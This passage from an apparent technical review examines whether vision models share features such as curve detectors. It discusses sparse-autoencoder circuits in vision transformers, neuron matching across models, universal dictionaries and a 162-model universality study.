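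This test is still weaker than the one the ten InceptionV1 neurons passed. For each angle, the researchers plotted only the strongest response over all patches and curvatures, and they report no control with corners and no test with rotated photographs. A patch in the supervised model is also only 16 pixels wide. InceptionV1's detectors respond most strongly to arcs with a 60-pixel radius, and over 16 pixels such an arc departs from a straight line by only about half a pixel. The transformer features must therefore either respond to much tighter curves or combine information from several patches. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities because it used images with a curve in every patch.

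The study reports no high-low frequency detectors. The researchers list low-frequency textures among the features they consider common to both kinds of network, but detecting low-frequency texture is only part of what a high-low frequency detector does. I wouldn't read much into the absence, because the annotators saw only 200 features per layer, from dictionaries that hold more than 3,000 in some layers, and had no category for changes in texture. They also had no category for curves, which they grouped with lines.

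The researchers did find position detectors, which respond to particular rows, columns or patches whatever the image shows. Together, these detectors cover the whole image, and they become more diffuse in deeper layers. The researchers liken them to features in language models that track a word's place in the text, and attribute the detectors to the position signal that a transformer adds to each patch. So the early layers share some features with InceptionV1 and others with language models.

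### A circuit for one curve feature

To trace circuits, the researchers replaced each layer's residual stream with its SAE features plus an error term for whatever the SAE had missed. They call this the residual replacement model. It averages each feature over all patches and connects features in neighbouring layers. The strength of the connection from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is

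$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

where $m$ is the quantity to explain, such as the score for a class, and $u'$ is the median value of $u$ over the dataset. The last factor measures how unusual $u$ is on this image. The other two measure how sensitive $d$ is to $u$, and $m$ to $d$. This is attribution patching, a cheap approximation to setting $u$ back to its usual value and measuring the effect on $m$ through $d$. The researchers started with the most important features in the last layer, chose the features in the layer before with the strongest connections to them, and repeated this back to the first layer. They also corrected the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers.

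A circuit's faithfulness here is the share of the class score that it recovers when only its features are active and all others are fixed at their medians. The table gives averages over circuits of many sizes, on 1,500 ImageNet images.

| Circuit made from | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen SAE features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Neurons, with the full method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
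| SAE features, with the full method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The gap between neurons and SAE features supports the worry about superposition. In CLIP, circuits of neurons perform barely better than randomly chosen features. But these figures concern class predictions, so we can't use them to judge how accurate the account of any curve detector is.

For the curve circuit in the supervised model, the researchers let $m$ be the activation of L3#801 (feature 801 in layer 3), which responds to the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features in layer 0 feed a line detector, L1#299. Line detectors combine into a curve detector, L2#579, and curve and line detectors combine into the more complex curve detector L3#801. The appendix adds one curve circuit each for DINOv2 and CLIP, in which lines at different angles also combine into curves.

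The researchers call the circuit "mechanistically similar" to InceptionV1's. The order of the steps is similar, and it is encouraging that models with three different kinds of training all build curves from lines. But almost any network that builds curves from simpler parts would detect lines first, so the order alone can't distinguish one mechanism from another. The study doesn't test for the more distinctive parts of the InceptionV1 circuit: the arc of positive weights, the inhibition from opposite-facing curves and the rotation of the pattern across the family.

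Averaging over patches would hide such an arc. The strength of a connection is really a sum over pairs of patches,

$$I(u \to d) = \sum_i \sum_j I(u_i \to d_j)$$

where $u_i$ is the earlier feature at patch $i$ and $d_j$ the later one at patch $j$. The sum would be the same whether the pieces of line lay along an arc or in a scattered heap. Adding up everything at once makes the calculation about 200 times faster, which matters for tracing whole class predictions. For a single curve feature at a single patch, though, one backward pass through the network would give the contributions from every patch separately. Sorting them by their distance and direction from $j$ would produce something very like the 5×5 grids in InceptionV1.

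The connections also depend on the image, because $u$ and the gradients do, whereas InceptionV1's weights are the same for every image. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) raise this as a general problem with circuits of SAE features in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*. They studied how CLIP and DINO models recognise abstract ideas, such as anger, in icons. They used transcoders, which are small networks that imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations, and found that colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers. But they too averaged over patches and traced a separate circuit for each image.

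### How information moves between patches

The residual replacement model also does not show what attention does. Each transformer layer has several attention heads and an MLP, a small network that processes each patch separately. The gradients pass through both, so the connection strengths reflect their combined effect without showing which of them produced it. The MLPs might build a curve detector without attention if the curve fits inside one patch. If the curve spans several patches, attention must combine the pieces, which would be a different mechanism from InceptionV1's fixed grids of weights.

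In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) built a replacement for CLIP's MLPs that uses features from several layers, but they left the attention heads unchanged.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, built circuits directly from attention heads and MLPs. An edge in these circuits means that one component's output reaches another through the residual stream. For each ImageNet class, they paired photographs with copies in which software removed the object and filled in the background. They then tested the edges one at a time, replacing what each carried on the original photograph with what it carried on the altered copy, and dropped the edge if the class score hardly changed. In a supervised vision transformer, fewer than 10% of the edges were enough for near-perfect accuracy on the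 class.

This tests each connection by intervening on it, without relying on gradients, and shows that a small part of the network's connections can carry the information for a class. It doesn't identify what any connection carries, and none of the circuits is for curves. To keep the search manageable, the team treated all the heads in a layer as a single receiver, so the circuits show which head sent a signal but not which head used it.

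The circuits also varied when the team repeated the search for the same class with different photographs. Two circuits typically shared 60–80% of the edges that appeared in either, and edges from attention heads were the least stable. Żukowska and colleagues suggest that the network has several overlapping ways to do the same job. If so, two models could share a mechanism even when their published circuits differ, and a fair comparison would first have to measure how much the circuits vary within each model.

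## Evidence from statistical matching across many models

The studies described so far mostly looked for a known feature, such as a curve detector, in another network. Other researchers don't choose a feature in advance. They run the same images through many models and measure which responses recur. This lets them compare more models than anyone could inspect by hand, and it can reveal shared features that nobody thought to look for. But they measure correlation, which Olah and colleagues considered suggestive but not conclusive.

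### Neurons that are each other's closest match

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared eight models: three ResNet50s with different kinds of training, two vision transformers, and three generators, which produce images instead of analysing them. The researchers had a generator produce 1,600 images and ran these through the other models. Each neuron gives a map of where in an image it responds. After resizing the maps to match, the researchers computed the correlation between every neuron $u$ in one model and every neuron $v$ in the other:

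$$r(u,v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\frac{(u_t-\mu_u)(v_t-\mu_v)}{\sigma_u\,\sigma_v}$$

Here $t$ runs over all $N$ positions in all the images, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. The comparison covered all layers, so an early neuron in one model could match a late one in another.

For each neuron, the researchers then listed the five neurons in the other model that correlated with it most. Two neurons are "best buddies" if each is on the other's list. Requiring both removes one-sided matches. If a model has no nose detector, for example, the closest match to another model's nose detector might be a face neuron, but the face neuron will probably have better matches. If a generator neuron has a best buddy in every other model compared, the whole group is called a Rosetta Neuron. After the researchers grouped near-duplicates, about 50 shared concepts typically remained,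 including colours, shading, contours, and parts such as heads and hands.

The label "contours" comes closest to the Circuits findings, but it would also fit a neuron that responds to outlines in any direction, whereas a curve detector has a preferred orientation.

The generator also allowed a partial check of what matched neurons respond to. One shared concept could have been either the colour red or hats. The researchers searched for new generated images that reproduced the neurons' response map, and the results suggested the concept was red. However, the search used the generator's own neuron, so the matching neuron in another model could still have been responding partly to hats.

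### Shared neurons in larger models

Three of the researchers behind that study later asked what happens to the shared neurons as models grow. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule, under which two neurons match only if each is the other's closest counterpart. They studied vision transformers from three families (OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio), with between 80 million and 5 billion parameters. Using 50,000 generated images, they matched neurons between each transformer and a generator of similar size.

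The number of shared neurons $R$ followed a power law, $R = c\,x^{\alpha}$, where $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. At $\alpha = 0.6$, models with ten times as many neurons have about four times as many shared neurons, so the fraction that is shared falls by about 60%. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend, so the matching rule alone can't explain the power law.

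Dravid and colleagues attribute the trend to superposition. In their account, the most important features each have a dedicated neuron, which can be matched in other networks. Less important features have to share neurons, and each network mixes them differently. In their mathematical model, the $r$-th most important feature has importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and the number of matching neurons then grows as $x^{1/\beta}$. The model also predicts that matching neurons become more selective as networks grow, while the rest become more mixed.

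To test this, the researchers showed the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. The proportion of "yes" answers rose with model size for shared neurons and fell for the others. GPT-5.4's judgments are noisy. When asked to predict which new images would activate a neuron, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But a separate statistical measure of selectivity showed a similar divergence between the two groups of neurons in OpenCLIP.

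This may help explain why the Circuits team kept finding the same features by looking at single neurons. The neurons easiest to interpret are also the most likely to recur. It also means that looking at single neurons will miss a larger share of what models represent as they get larger.

In DINOv3, however, the number of shared neurons did not rise steadily with model size. Dravid and colleagues suspect this is because of an addition to its training that constrains the intermediate layers. If so, the training method affects whether features line up with single neurons. They also found that shared neurons shift towards specialised subjects as models grow, and that removing these neurons does disproportionate damage, but both findings come only from language models.

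### One dictionary for three models

Matching single neurons can't find a feature that one of the models spreads over several neurons. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained one sparse autoencoder on three vision transformers at once: DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned to match images with text), and a model trained on ImageNet labels. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share a list of 6,144 features.

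At each training step, the method picks one model $i$ at random, encodes its final-layer activations as a short list of active features $Z^{(i)}$, and uses that list to reconstruct the activations of all three. The error to minimise is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big\lVert A^{(j)} - Z^{(i)}D^{(j)}\big\rVert$$

where $A^{(j)}$ holds model $j$'s activations and $D^{(j)}$ is its decoder. A feature in one model is therefore especially useful if it also helps to predict what the other two are doing.

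More than 1,000 features fired about equally often in all three models. To check whether they also fired at the same things, the researchers counted how often a feature fired in every model on the same patch. This happened in 50–80% of cases for roughly the hundred features that contributed most to the reconstruction, and gradually less often for the rest. They conclude that the most important features are also the most universal. Part of that relationship follows from how they measured it, because a feature that fires often scores higher on both importance and universality.

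The shared features include colours, crosses, dog faces and curves. When the researchers optimised an image for each model to activate the same curve feature, the image for DINOv2 had larger curves than the others. Interestingly, the final layers of these models represent curves, even though InceptionV1's curve detectors are in an early layer. But "curves" describes a single dictionary entry, so we can't tell from it whether these models have a family of curve features for different orientations.

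Some features fired only for DINOv2. Several concern perspective, such as lines that converge towards a vanishing point. Others are fairly simple geometric features: the corners of box-shaped objects, their top faces, and the brim lines of domed objects. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute these DINOv2-specific features to the model's training, which rewards consistency between different views of an image. So low-level features are not always universal, at least in the final layer, though the other two models could still have corner detectors in earlier layers.

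Training a shared dictionary on all three models can also make their features look more alike than they are. Only 38% of the shared dictionary's features had a close counterpart in an SAE trained on the ImageNet model alone. The figure was 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. The researchers suggest that joint training finds features that separate training misses, but it may instead merge different features that tend to occur together. For example, one shared feature responds to brown grass, but for some of the models the optimised image also contained birds.

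### What 162 models have in common

The largest comparison is *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026). It covers 162 models, including InceptionV1 and all three architectures Nanda asked about. Each model processed 22,248 photographs, twelve for each of 1,854 kinds of object. The main analysis uses the penultimate layer, the last one before the output.

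Instead of comparing neurons, the researchers compared which photographs each model treats as similar. If $z_i$ is the list of activations for photograph $i$, the similarity of two photographs is

$$S_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly that happens. The researchers then approximated each model's table of similarities as $S \approx WW^{\top}$, where $W$ has a row for each photograph, 50 columns, and no negative entries. Each column is a "dimension" that gives every photograph a score. One dimension might give high scores to food and another to round metal objects. Two photographs count as similar if they score highly on the same dimensions.

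Since every model saw the same photographs, the columns are directly comparable. For each pair of models, the researchers matched the 50 dimensions one to one, choosing the arrangement with the greatest total agreement. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models. For dimension $k$ of model $m$, with $M = 162$,

$$U(m,k) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m'\neq m}\cos^2\!\big(w_{m,k},\,w_{m',\pi(k)}\big)$$

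where $w_{m,k}$ is the dimension's column of scores and $\pi(k)$ is its partner in model $m'$. The squared cosine is 1 if the two columns are proportional and 0 if no photograph scores on both. Unrelated columns usually overlap a little, so the researchers corrected each value for the agreement they found after shuffling the photographs.

The 8,100 dimensions had universality scores between 0.0003 and 0.54. When the researchers repeated the factorization on the same model from different starting points, the median agreement was 0.84, which serves as a ceiling for these scores. So even the most universal dimensions fall well short of appearing unchanged in every model. The ceiling would be lower if it accounted for the differences that retraining the network would introduce.

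Volunteers recruited online then looked at the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 representative dimensions and judged whether they shared a concept, a visual property, both or neither. The answer was "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions, which therefore had no clear interpretation. This was true of only 4% of the most universal dimensions, while 80% involved a shared concept. The labels were somewhat unreliable, since random halves of the raters reached the same majority label only 57% of the time. But the main result doesn't depend on them. Universality also rose with how well the meanings of the objects' names predicted a dimension's scores, and was unrelated to how well simple image statistics predicted them.

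### What did not explain universality

Among 64 models trained on the same ImageNet task, architecture had no statistically significant effect on average universality. A larger training set also had no significant effect in a comparison of twelve models, and universality had no reliable relationship with model size across all 162. The scores changed little when the researchers compared each model only with models of other architecture types, which is good evidence that the shared dimensions aren't specific to one kind of network.

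The evidence about training objectives is less clear. The objective made no significant difference in most comparisons, but some of these were small. In one comparison of ten self-supervised ResNet50s, the estimated effect was large but not statistically significant. In another, of 25 ResNet50s trained on the same pictures for different tasks, the task mattered a good deal. Object classification produced the most universal dimensions, and removing noise from images produced the least universal. The training pictures can matter too, since a model trained only on faces scored about half as high as similar models trained on varied objects. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor accounts for universality, which is compatible with some factors having an effect.

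Training clearly matters. Trained models averaged 0.196, while untrained networks averaged 0.047 against the trained models, barely above the 0.030 for random noise. But untrained networks compared only with one another averaged 0.223. Networks can therefore match one another before any training, because they process the same photographs in similar ways.

### Early features and conceptual dimensions

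These results seem to conflict with the Circuits thread. The most universal dimensions in the 162-model study are conceptual, while the thread's best candidates for universal features, curve and high-low frequency detectors, are in early layers and unrelated to concepts.

Most of the conflict comes from the choice of layer. The penultimate layer holds what a model needs just before it produces its output, and a curve detector from the first third of the network may not survive there in recognisable form. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis at three earlier depths, measured on a scale from 0 (the input) to 1 (the penultimate layer). The last two columns show how strongly a dimension's universality correlates with the share of raters who saw a concept in it, and with the share who could interpret it at all.

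| Depth | Average universality | Correlation with seeing a concept | Correlation with interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.377 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.349 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 1 (penultimate) | 0.196 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Models agree most in their early layers, as one would expect from the Circuits thread. Raters labelled only 3% of the dimensions at depth 0.1 as purely conceptual and 14% as a mixture of conceptual and visual. The claim that universal dimensions are conceptual is mainly about which dimensions recur within a late layer, and doesn't mean that late layers are more universal than early ones.

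The two sets of findings are compatible, but the early-layer results don't directly support universal curve detectors. The averages come from separate comparisons at each depth, so the differences between them are only a rough guide. Some of the early agreement may also arise without learning, as with the untrained networks, though the researchers tested those only at the penultimate layer. Each dimension also gives a whole photograph one score, while a curve detector responds to a particular part of it. And we can't tell from the raters' four labels whether any early dimension tracks curves or changes in texture.

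### Why a match is not a mechanism

Comparing similarities has the advantage that it doesn't matter how a model divides a feature among its neurons. If we rotate all of a layer's activations by a matrix $Q$, every neuron may respond differently, but

$$\lVert Qz_i - Qz_j\rVert = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert$$

so the table of similarities stays exactly the same. For the same reason, the table can't tell us whether a model has ten clean curve neurons or represents the same curves as combinations of other neurons. It tells us even less about the weights that produced them.

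Matching individual neurons keeps that information but has a different weakness. In the mathematical model of Dravid and colleagues, suppose that two neurons in different networks share a feature, and that this feature accounts for $s$ and $s'$ times as much of their variance as everything else they respond to. Their correlation is then

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s)(1+1/s')}}$$

If the feature accounts for 90% of the variance in both neurons, $s$ and $s'$ are 9 and the correlation is 0.9. If it accounts for half, the correlation is 0.5, and another neuron may well be a closer match. Failure to find a match is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

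The formula also assumes that different features are uncorrelated, so two neurons can correlate only if they share a feature. This assumption fails in real photographs, where fur and dogs often appear together, so a fur detector can match a dog detector.

Two neurons that detect exactly the same thing could have different circuits behind them, and none of these four studies compares the weights that build a shared feature in different models. Matching could still help by suggesting which neurons to compare. For example, the closest matches to InceptionV1's ten curve detectors in a ResNet or ConvNeXt would be good candidates for the closer tests that Olah and colleagues called for.
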